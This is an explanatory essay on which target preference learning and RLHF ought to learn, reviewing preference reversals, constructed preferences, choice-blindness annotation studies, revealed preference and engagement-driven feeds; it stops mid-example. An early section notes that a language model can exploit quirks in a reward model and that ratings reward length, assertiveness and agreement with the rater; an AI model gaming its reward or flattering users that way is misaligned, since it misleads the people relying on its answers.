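# Procedure-invariant targets for learning human preferences

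## Procedure invariance and what a learning target must do

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their judgments about options. A system may learn from ratings, comparisons between two outputs, choices people make for their own reasons, or written instructions. The best-known use today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of large language models use to try to make a model's answers more helpful or less harmful. But the same person can rank the same two options differently depending on the elicitation procedure, meaning the response format, wording, order, incentives, time and information that come with the question. Psychologists and economists have studied one form of this effect, preference reversal, since the early 1970s. When a rating and a comparison conflict, someone has to decide which one the system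 should learn to predict, or whether it should have a different target. Other possible targets include the ranking implied by people's behavior, the ranking on which several methods agree, what people would want if they knew more or reasoned better, and what they conclude after deliberation.

### From a judgment to a trained model

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt or rate a single one. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgments by giving each response a score. Developers then fine-tune the language model so that its responses score well. In that last stage, the reward model replaces the annotators on responses they never saw, so the language model can exploit any quirk the reward model picked up from their answers.

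The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

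Real annotators' choices need not fit any such set of scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analysed what the training recovers when they don't. For any dataset of comparisons, they define a conditional preference distribution, which is how often each of two responses wins when the pair is compared in a given context. If some set of scores can reproduce that distribution, Bradley–Terry training finds it. If none can, the training finds the closest approximation, giving the most weight to the pairs that occur most often in the data. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times out of three, and see each pair equally often. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model retains no information about the cycle.

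That result concerns the data. Pukdee and colleagues call the distribution in the data the target of learning, which is sensible for a statistical question. When the question is what people want, the target has to be what the system ought to get right. The comparisons are only evidence about that target, so a system can fit them perfectly and still miss it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists several known ways in which ratings reward features other than those the raters were supposed to judge: models trained to mimic human judgments favour longer responses, people take assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and they prefer responses that agree with them. More ratings of the same kind would not help a developer whose target is accuracy, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

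Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a developer who takes the target directly from the data must assume that each person has a preference about the responses, that the annotation task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the truth when annotators disagree. They accept these assumptions as a fair approximation when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for value-laden questions, where people may construct a preference while answering.

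The elicitation procedure matters for the second assumption, that the task captures the preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in how to collect preference data. If rankings and ratings measured the same quantity, that choice would depend on cost and precision. Some methods rely on their doing so. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) proposes algorithms that train on rankings together with the rated gap between two responses. They learn faster than methods using rankings alone, provided the ratings are consistent with the hidden reward behind the annotator's rankings. The annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, define comparisons in terms of ratings: "better" corresponds to a difference of one or two points in helpfulness, "much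 better" to at least two. An annotator who follows that rule cannot reveal a discrepancy between comparing and rating, even if separate questions would have exposed one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gives some reason to expect a discrepancy. It studied language models as evaluators, so it is only indirect evidence about people, but it found that comparison amplifies small differences of tone or style and can produce circular rankings.

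### What procedure invariance requires

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference yield the same ranking. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, treats it as the distinguishing feature of any theory of rational choice. In such a theory, people evaluate the consequences of their actions, and the evaluation does not depend on the process that leads from action to consequence. Economists had long taken this for granted.

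Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) define procedure invariance for prices in *The causes of preference reversal*. A person's selling price for a bet is the smallest sum for which she would give it up. Procedure invariance holds if she prefers the bet to a sum of money exactly when her selling price exceeds that sum.

One of their examples pairs a 28/36 chance of winning $10 (the safe bet) with a 3/36 chance of winning $100 (the long shot). On average the two bets pay about the same, $7.78 and $8.33. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet, but asks $9 for the long shot and $6 for the safe bet. By procedure invariance, she prefers the long shot to $7 in cash, and $7 to the safe bet. If her preferences are also transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), she must prefer the long shot to the safe bet,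 which contradicts her choice. So either her prices and her choices express different rankings, or her preferences are not transitive. Most of the later dispute is about how often each happens.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted the pattern after noticing that choices between bets followed the probabilities of winning, while prices followed the amounts to be won. In one of their 1971 experiments, with imaginary payoffs, 42.5% of all responses were standard reversals, in which a participant chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and 3.1% were the opposite kind, as Braga recounts. Economists suspected that people were answering carelessly because the questions were unpaid. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, giving one group of participants a flat seven dollars while another group played for real money. When participants chose the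 safe bet, their prices contradicted that choice 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the real-money group. Asking for the lowest price at which a person would sell might have set off a habit of bargaining, but asking instead for the sum at which she would be indifferent did little to reduce the reversals.

Some disagreement between two answers is inevitable, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days, with the same format and the same responses, and favoured the same side 68% of the time. A single mismatch between a price and a choice is therefore weak evidence of anything. Braga thinks the imbalance between the two directions of reversal matters more than the total number of reversals, because carelessness should produce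 reversals in both directions, and a ratio of more than ten to one needs another explanation.

### The 1990 experiment

Before Tversky and colleagues could attribute preference reversals to a failure of procedure invariance, they had to address how earlier experimenters elicited prices. In the usual method, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964, a participant states her minimum selling price for a bet, and a random device then makes an offer. If the offer reaches her price, she sells at the offer; otherwise she plays the bet. Overstating the price risks losing an offer she would have liked, and understating it risks selling for too little, so stating her true minimum seems best. It took more than a decade for anyone to notice that this reasoning depends on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two gambles should not change when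 both become part of the same larger gamble. A person who violates that axiom might state misleading prices even though her preferences are orderly.

Study 1 of the 1990 paper avoids the difficulty with an ordinal payoff scheme. Participants still stated selling prices and made choices, but nobody bought or sold anything. The experimenters drew one of the two tasks at random. If they drew the choice task, the participant played the bet she had chosen; if they drew the pricing task, she played the bet she had priced higher. Only the order of the prices affected what she received, so someone with one stable ranking had an incentive to express it in both tasks. The drawback is that a participant could double all her prices without losing anything, and the diagnosis that follows depends on the level of the prices as well as their order.

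To make that diagnosis, the experimenters added a sure amount of cash, X, and had participants choose between each bet and X as well as between the two bets. Suppose a participant shows a standard reversal and X lies between her two prices. She chose the safe bet over the long shot, but priced the long shot above X and the safe bet below X. Her two choices between a bet and the cash can then form four patterns.

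| Long shot or X? | Safe bet or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Her choices form a circle (intransitivity) |
| X | X | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| X | Safe bet | She overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safe bet |

Participants chose the safe bet in 74% of cases and gave it the higher price in 34%. Standard reversals made up 45% of responses and non-standard ones 4%. Of the 620 patterns that Tversky and colleagues could diagnose, 10% were intransitive and 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. They explained this by scale compatibility, the idea that a payoff in dollars weighs more heavily in an answer given in dollars than it does in a choice. (Contingent weighting, a model in which the weight on each attribute shifts with the task, generalizes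 the idea.)

Tversky and colleagues use "overpriced" to mean that a participant's price for the long shot is too high relative to her choices. They warn that the word does not imply the pricing is wrong, since one could say just as accurately that her choices undervalue the long shot. The experiment shows that the two procedures disagree. Deciding which is right requires a standard independent of both, which a learning target would have to provide.

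### Two later challenges to the diagnosis

The conclusion that intransitivity plays a minor part stood for about thirty years. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, argue that this conclusion was partly a product of the diagnostic rule. The rule covers only reversals in which X falls between the two prices, which excluded just under half of the reversals in the gambling study and almost two-thirds (192 of 296) in a companion study about delayed payments. The rule also cannot detect an overpriced safe bet or an underpriced long shot, whatever participants do.

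Li and Loomes illustrate the problem with delayed payments, where a smaller, sooner payment corresponds to the safe bet and a larger, later one to the long shot. Someone's choices against cash might imply that the later payment is worth £925 to her today and the sooner one £875, while she states values of £1,250 and £1,150 when asked directly. Yet she prefers the sooner payment when choosing between the two. An X of £1,200 lies between her stated values, and at that level she takes the cash over either payment. The 1990 rule therefore classifies her as overpricing only the later payment. It misses that she overpriced both and that her choices form a cycle, which would show up only at an X of around £900.

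In their own experiment, Li and Loomes used one pair of payments, £1,600 in eighteen months and £2,500 in five years, and asked every question four times to allow for noise. Participants chose between the two payments and valued each directly. They also chose between each payment and eleven immediate sums from £400 to £1,400, and Li and Loomes inferred a value from how often they chose the immediate sum. Of the 102 people in the main analysis, 47 chose the sooner payment more often but directly valued the later one higher, and one did the reverse, which agrees with the earlier work. When Li and Loomes used the values inferred from choices instead, the count was still 38 to 2, and it was 29 to 1 after they disregarded differences of £25 or less. A difference between pricing and choosing cannot explain these reversals, because both measures came from choices.

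It is less clear how far this applies to gambles, because the payments were hypothetical, participants saw a single pair, and the study concerned delay rather than risk. The critique of the diagnostic rule applies to both 1990 studies, but the new estimate of intransitivity applies only to delayed payments. Choosing between a delayed payment and cash could also be seen as a different procedure from choosing between two delayed payments, since cash prompts people to think in money. On that reading, intransitivity is hard to distinguish from the failure of invariance.

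In the same data, direct valuations of the later payment imply that people want an annual return of 10.8% for waiting, while choices imply 22.9%. For the sooner payment, the figures are 18.2% and 49.1%. Li and Loomes remark that the direct valuations are closer to the rates found in much economic activity, and that choice, which researchers often treat as the benchmark, may therefore be the procedure that distorts.

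Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, had participants value gambles in probabilities instead of cash. Participants who held a sum of cash named the probability of winning a prize at which they would swap the cash for the gamble. Standard reversals fell from 45% of cases with cash prices to 17% with probabilities, while non-standard reversals rose from about 3% to 10%. The probability format allowed only one kind of reversal for any given pair, so it is fairer to compare the totals, roughly 48% and 27%. A model in which people choose with some randomness, fitted to each of the 60 participants, could account for about as many reversals as remained under the probability format, but for fewer than half of the standard reversals under cash prices. Collins and James conclude that the mismatch of units and the randomness of choice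 together are enough to explain preference reversals.

Their other results cast doubt on treating agreement between procedures as a sign of truth. The experiment included questions with only one defensible answer, such as what price to put on a guaranteed $12. Ignoring misses of a cent or a percentage point, 30% of participants failed both of these checks under the probability format and 17% under the cash format. The probability format agreed better with people's choices, but by this measure they made more mistakes in it, and Collins and James suggest that the better match may rest on shared irrationality. Their estimates of each participant's risk aversion also did not correlate across procedures. Someone who looked cautious when choosing was no more likely than anyone else to look cautious when pricing. How erratic each person's answers were did carry over, at least in part.

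### Three tests for a target

Any candidate target must be determinate, meaning that its definition settles which of two options ranks higher, at least for the options the system will have to choose between. Circular choices of the kind Li and Loomes report don't settle this, and a definition that ranks only some of those pairs meets the requirement only in part. A trained reward model's scores don't show whether the target is determinate, because the model scores every response whether or not the people whose preferences it was trained on had a ranking.

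A learning target must also be measurable. Someone must be able to estimate it from what real people say or do, with reasonable effort and expense, and to find out when the estimate is wrong. A count of what annotators picked easily meets this requirement, but what an annotator would pick if she knew every relevant fact is harder to estimate because no such annotator exists to ask.

The target must also hold across procedures, so that equivalent ways of asking lead to the same ranking. Whether it does depends on which ways of asking count as equivalent. When Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether harm ratings survive a change of wording, they took seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three pairs meant the same thing and four did not. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of an annotator's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. A reader who thought two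 of those wordings differed in danger would count fewer failures. Braga makes a similar allowance in economics, where people may care about the process itself, in which case it belongs among the consequences they are evaluating.

A target can pass all three tests and still be useless. Alphabetical order is determinate, easy to measure and the same however anyone asks, but it has no connection with what people want. The tests only help choose among targets that plausibly represent a person's preferences. RLHF's default target, the response annotators pick when they see two side by side, is one of these. It is easy to measure, but it gives no ranking where the picks are cyclic, and its definition ties it to a single procedure.

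## Whether a preference exists before the question is asked

The 1990 experiment showed that the prices people put on bets are inconsistent with their choices between them. It did not show whether the participants had any preference between the two bets before the experimenters asked. If they did, at least one of the procedures measured it incorrectly, and better measurement might recover it. If they didn't, a learning system would need some other target.

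### Stored, discovered or constructed

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to distinguish views of what a value is. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, a preference is like body temperature, which people report as best they can, possibly with bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to the view that people construct a preference while answering.

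The first two umpires both represent the view that preferences are stored. If that view is right, the target exists before any question is asked, and ratings and comparisons measure it. More measurements reduce random error, but a systematic bias remains until someone estimates it and corrects for it. The Bradley–Terry model fits this view because it assumes that each option has a hidden score.

Charles Plott, who had set out with David Grether to discredit preference reversals in 1979, took a different position in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people learn about their own attitudes, such as how much they dislike risk, much as they learn about their surroundings. They may answer an unfamiliar question inconsistently at first, but practice, feedback and incentives lead them towards a stable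 ranking. On this view the preference exists before the question is asked, but a novice's single unpaid answer is weak evidence of it.

Slovic thinks that for many decisions people have no existing ranking of the options. They build one using whatever strategy suits the task, such as starting from a salient number and adjusting it, or taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. Slovic describes a study in which respondents compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they chose directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives only 4% of the time. Slovic explains that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason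 to give for a choice, whereas filling in a number requires people to trade lives against money. If Slovic is right that people construct their preferences, a different procedure produces a different preference, and it makes no sense to ask which procedure measured the preference more accurately.

Disagreement between procedures does not by itself show that people had no preference before the question was asked. Someone with a settled ranking could misreport it in one direction when pricing and in the other when choosing. Evidence about how people reach their answers is more informative. In a 1989 study that Slovic also reviews, Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long participants looked at each bet's probabilities and payoffs. Participants who produced reversals spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't reverse showed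 little difference. Someone reporting a stored ranking would have less reason to study the bets differently in the two tasks, although she would still need to convert that ranking into a price.

Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 essay, *Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?*, describes a range of positions between these views. At one extreme, people have articulated values, with an answer ready for any question. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out an answer to anything more specific. In between, they have partial perspectives, which are stable views on parts of an issue. A target could then be determinate at one level but not at another. For example, an annotator might care firmly about both honesty and kindness but have no ranking of two replies that trade one against the other. Slovic applies his own claim only to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar,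 such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies.

### What repeated markets do to valuations

If people discover their preferences, their answers should settle with enough practice, and irrelevant cues should not affect where they settle. Researchers can test this in experimental markets, where participants can price the same bet several times and see the results.

Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared markets with individual tasks. One market was a second-price auction, where a trader's own bid helps decide whether she trades but another trader's bid sets the price, so she does best by stating her true value. By the fifth repetition, the usual pattern of reversals had disappeared, which looks as if traders had discovered preferences they already held. But when participants priced bets individually, using the random-offer method of Becker,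 DeGroot and Marschak, their results resembled the auction's in the first round but not in the fifth. Repetition alone was therefore not enough to produce the auction's result.

Unlike an individual task, a market penalizes mistakes and announces prices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, saw that these features lead to rival explanations for changes in traders' valuations. Traders may be learning to act on underlying preferences, or they may be adjusting their preferences to the prices they see, which Loomes and colleagues call shaping. In an experiment on the gap between what people will pay for something and what they will accept to give it up, they found that valuations drifted towards market prices.

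The two explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same behaviour. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £5 to a trader, but she asks £8 for it. If the market price is £6, she misses a sale she would have welcomed, so she has a reason to lower her asking price. Lowering it also brings it closer to the market price, so an observer can't tell whether she learned from her mistake or just followed the price. If the market price is £10, she sells the ticket for £10, just as she would have if she had asked £5. Her mistake makes no difference to the outcome, so she can't learn from it, and if her asking price then drifts towards £10, the drift must come from shaping.

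Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, designed an experiment around such cases. They had 204 students sell lotteries in groups of five or seven, repeating each auction eight times. The lotteries existed only in the laboratory, so the price reflected other people's attitudes to risk and did not help a trader judge what a lottery was worth to them. In one part of the experiment, they influenced the prices participants expected before trading began. In another, they repeatedly exposed traders to prices so favourable or unfavourable that mistakes cost them nothing. Both manipulations pulled valuations towards the price cues. Isoni and colleagues then put traders whose valuations had moved in the same direction into markets where mistakes did have a cost. This sometimes weakened the effect of the cues but did not remove it.

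A defender of the discovery view could reply that these traders had little chance to discover their preferences, because nobody played out a lottery until the last round was over. People may learn whether they like a food by eating it, and seeing a price is a poor substitute for that experience. The results in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) are harder to reconcile with discovery. A moderate amount of market exposure eliminated the typical preference reversal, but continued exposure produced the opposite one. If participants had been approaching a stable ranking, they should have stayed there once they reached it. Had the experiment stopped after moderate exposure, they would have appeared to have reached one.

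None of this shows that people come to the market without preferences. Isoni and colleagues call the idea that preferences are completely malleable "too extreme", and think their results are compatible with underlying preferences of some kind that outside influences can shift. Those preferences could still be a target for learning, but an imprecise one, and more practice doesn't reliably make it more precise. Annotation helps even less than a market, because an annotator who picks the worse of two medical explanations doesn't have to act on it, loses no money, and usually never finds out it was worse.

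### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

Survey researchers have long worried that some answers express no view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same questions, asked months apart, had little relation to each other on several political issues. He concluded that many of them had no attitude to measure. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and surveys that add a "don't know" option get very different results. A non-attitude differs from a constructed preference, which draws on considerations the person cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks response A over response B in 75% of contexts, a developer could defensibly treat this as a weak preference for A. They object to doing so when there is no preference behind the answers, or when the answers vary with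 something the model should ignore, such as surface wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined how often annotators contradict themselves in two existing datasets, PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. They used a language model's numerical representations of text to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a conflict when the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

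The PluriHarms figure depends heavily on which prompts count as similar. All 673 observations come from the seven prompt pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues used to test the effect of wording. They expected annotators to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other in the four pairs that differ in meaning (392 observations). On the three equivalent pairs, about 82 of 281 ratings differed by more than 15 points, which accounts for roughly a third of the 240 conflicts. On the other four pairs, 31 ratings differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That leaves about half of the 240 as cases in which annotators apparently rated the more harmful prompt higher, as they should have. The headline rate therefore does not estimate how often people lack a preference, though the remaining conflicts still matter. One annotator, for example, gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear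 reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

PRISM allows a cleaner comparison because some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which these ratings conflicted, by 35 points on average, and sorted them into four types.

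| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

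Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because they conflict, so the cases illustrate what conflicts look like but not how common they are. The sorting also relies on a judgment about content. They class a conflict as a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and as construction when it raises competing considerations. Conflicts over generic content were therefore likely to be classed as non-attitudes, and all of them were. The unstable scores for "Hello" also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that a person may have no idea what number a greeting deserves. She may still be quite sure that she prefers it to an insult, so unstable scores don't prove an unstable ranking.

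Inconsistency affected the labels a developer would use. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They infer that inconsistency is not symmetric noise that would cancel out across many raters. Part of the pattern could come from the rating scale. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 cannot produce a 15-point gap, so if most prompts in a harm dataset seem dangerous, strict raters will tend to look consistent. Whatever the cause, the filter gives stricter annotators more influence, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the resulting reward model would be better.

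Using consistency to decide which preferences are genuine creates a deeper difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that a genuine preference should show up consistently under equivalent ways of measuring it, which makes procedure invariance part of the definition. The evidence then can't tell us whether people's preferences really are invariant, because answers that change with the procedure don't count as genuine. A person whose priorities shift with the context would fail the test even if she endorsed each of her answers.

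Passing the test is also inconclusive. Some participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments kept to the same reversal even when it allowed the experimenters to take money from them repeatedly. Their prices and their choices were each consistent but conflicted with each other, so repeating either question alone would not have revealed the conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, even if the developer meant something else. Consistency suggests that something stable produced the answers, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it was a preference about the options, a habit of using the scale or a fixed reading of the instructions.

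### Fifty annotators and their swapped choices

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option one chose has been replaced with the one rejected. In the original experiments, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly switched the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made.

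Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same manipulation on preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices in writing. On four trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, with a heading saying they had selected it. The page had no label and no second response for comparison. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that attributed Lucifer's title "morning star" to Venus appearing in the morning sky. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

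Wu takes the results as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. But an annotator who chose for good reasons could still miss a swap. To notice it, she has to remember the text she chose, recognize that the text on the screen is different, and be willing to blame the website rather than her own memory.

The written explanations suggest that many participants kept part of their original judgment. Wu used language models to code which of the two responses the content of each explanation came from, and checked their coding.

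| Content of the explanation | Number of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Explicitly reported the swap | 18 |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 |
| Matched the swapped-in response | 42 |
| Too vague to match either | 71 |

After undetected swaps, 62% of the explanations specific enough to trace still matched the original choice. Wu treats these as signs of implicit memory. Nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire, so some may have noticed and kept quiet. Remembering a choice does not prove that a preference came before it, since a person can remember a judgment she constructed a minute earlier. But the explanations do weaken the inference that a person who fails to detect a swap had nothing in mind.

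Wu argues that silent noticing makes no difference to a developer, because a participant who doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label behind. That would be true if the system recorded the swapped response, but ordinary annotation records the response the person clicked, before any explanation, and nobody swaps it. The 91% therefore measures how often people fail to correct a false record of their choice, and is little evidence of how many ordinary labels are wrong. It does undermine one possible safeguard, showing annotators their choices and asking them to confirm or explain them.

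Other studies that Wu cites give the constructed view more support. People who accepted a swapped face carried the false preference into later choices, and voters who accepted reversed answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In both cases, a false report of a preference helped to create one. Even so, the participants may have had an earlier preference that the experimenters changed. Asking for the same choice again without any manipulation would show whether they did, and Wu lists such a retest as future work.

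### Where a prior preference is likely

The evidence is consistent with people having preferences before they are asked on some questions but not on others. When one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, people probably have a stable preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, and forming a preference when asked is unlikely to change the ranking. For such pairs, a developer can reasonably treat disagreement between procedures as measurement error and try to reduce it.

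It is more doubtful that people have existing preferences on value-laden questions, though unfamiliarity may be more of a problem than the values themselves. In earlier choice-blindness experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, compared with 13% for faces and 9% for Wu's AI responses. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the order makes sense if people hold firmer views on familiar issues. Someone may have a settled opinion about euthanasia but none about which of two chatbot replies discusses it with the right balance of sympathy and neutrality. She has to decide on the spot, and the wording or the rating scale can influence which considerations she thinks of first.

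Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic faced the same problem with surveys that asked the public to price wetlands or clean air. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), they proposed that survey designers act as architects who help people build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists who uncover one. Someone then has to choose and justify the method of building. A developer who wants to avoid that choice can leave the doubtful pairs unranked, or infer what people want from evidence other than their answers to questions.

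## Preferences revealed in behaviour

People also express preferences without being asked, by buying one thing rather than another or by closing a video halfway through. A revealed preference is a ranking inferred from what a person chooses or does. If someone takes x when they could have had y, the observer infers that they prefer x to y. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that recommender systems, which select songs, posts or videos for each user, already learn from past behaviour in this way.

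As a learning target, revealed preference refers to choices people make for their own purposes. This excludes annotators' choices, which are also behaviour, because annotators choose for pay and don't bear the consequences of the response they pick.

### The case for learning from behaviour

People choose differently when their choices have real consequences. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury compared choices between gambles that paid real money with choices between imaginary ones. Participants avoided risk more when the money was real. They also became more cautious as the real stakes rose, but not as the imaginary stakes did. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites this as a reason to distrust hypothetical questions when fitting an AI agent to its user's attitude to risk.

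Advocates of learning preferences from behaviour see several advantages. An investment assistant could learn from its user's record in a trading app, so lapses in her memory or a wish to make a good impression wouldn't distort what it learned. The record might also include the prices of other stocks she could have bought on the day of each trade. And because the record would consist of trades, which the assistant will also make for her, it wouldn't have to infer from questionnaire answers how she would trade.

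Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that an artificial agent can observe behaviour as it happens and respond in real time. Without waiting for instructions, it could also avoid doing things nobody wants. Platforms can collect such data from millions of people at little cost, but a click is evidence of a ranking only if the observer knows what else the person was considering. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a user may have checked fewer alternatives than the system assumes, in which case the system infers preferences she never expressed.

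### Defaults and menus

The menu, the default, the timing and the interface are part of the procedure that elicits behaviour, just as the format of a question is part of a survey. A traveller who books one of the three flights on the first screen reveals little about whether she would have preferred a flight on the fourth screen. Someone who watches the next video may have wanted it, or autoplay may have started it before she decided.

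Defaults are the clearest case, because changing the default doesn't change the options. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study what economists can still infer about preferences when choices depend on features like defaults, and apply their methods to data on automatic enrolment in pension plans.

Suppose an employer enrols one group of new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and 90% stay in. A similar group has to opt in, and 50% do. If nobody defies the default by joining only when they have to opt in, then 50% of staff would join under either rule, 10% would stay out under either rule, and the other 40% go along with whatever default the employer sets. Among the 60% who choose consistently, five in six prefer the plan. If some staff do defy the default, the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer the plan is still at least five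 in six.

The preferences of the remaining 40% are harder to infer. They may have kept the default because they found the form a nuisance, put it off, never noticed the default, or took it as advice. If their preferences are unknown, the share of all staff who prefer the plan could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The consistent choosers may be a poor guide to the rest, since people with strong reasons to save are probably more willing to fill in a form. Goldin and Reck conclude that estimating the whole population's preferences requires evidence on how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. A developer could instead keep only the rankings that hold under every default, roughly as Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation does, but that gives no ranking for the 40%.

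### A feed that holds attention

Social media platforms choose which posts users see first, usually by predicting which ones each user will engage with. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the algorithm selected tweets that users said they wanted.

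Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. For political content, then, a platform that infers what people want from the time they spend would probably reach a different conclusion from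 one that asks them.

This evidence is weaker than a preference reversal in a single person, because Twitter measured time on the platform across whole feeds and in a different group of users, while Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets. People might also value a feed for keeping them informed even when it contains tweets they dislike. The chronological feed is also not a measure of what users want without interference, because earlier recommendations influenced whom they chose to follow.

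Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the roughly twenty tweets by each user's stated wishes. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but the reduction in hostility came almost entirely from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulation is weak evidence of what a platform could offer, because it had so few tweets to choose from and about half of them were selected for engagement. It does suggest that users would ask for some of the hostility in their feeds.

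### Longer sessions with no benefit

People might spend time on content they don't want because they find it hard to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill the bowl or move it out of reach.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item of content is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, she wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but with probability p the impulsive self moves on to the next one before she can leave. Provided she visits at all, the expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, S, are:

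T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she consumed after she had had enough. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a platform tries two changes to its content:

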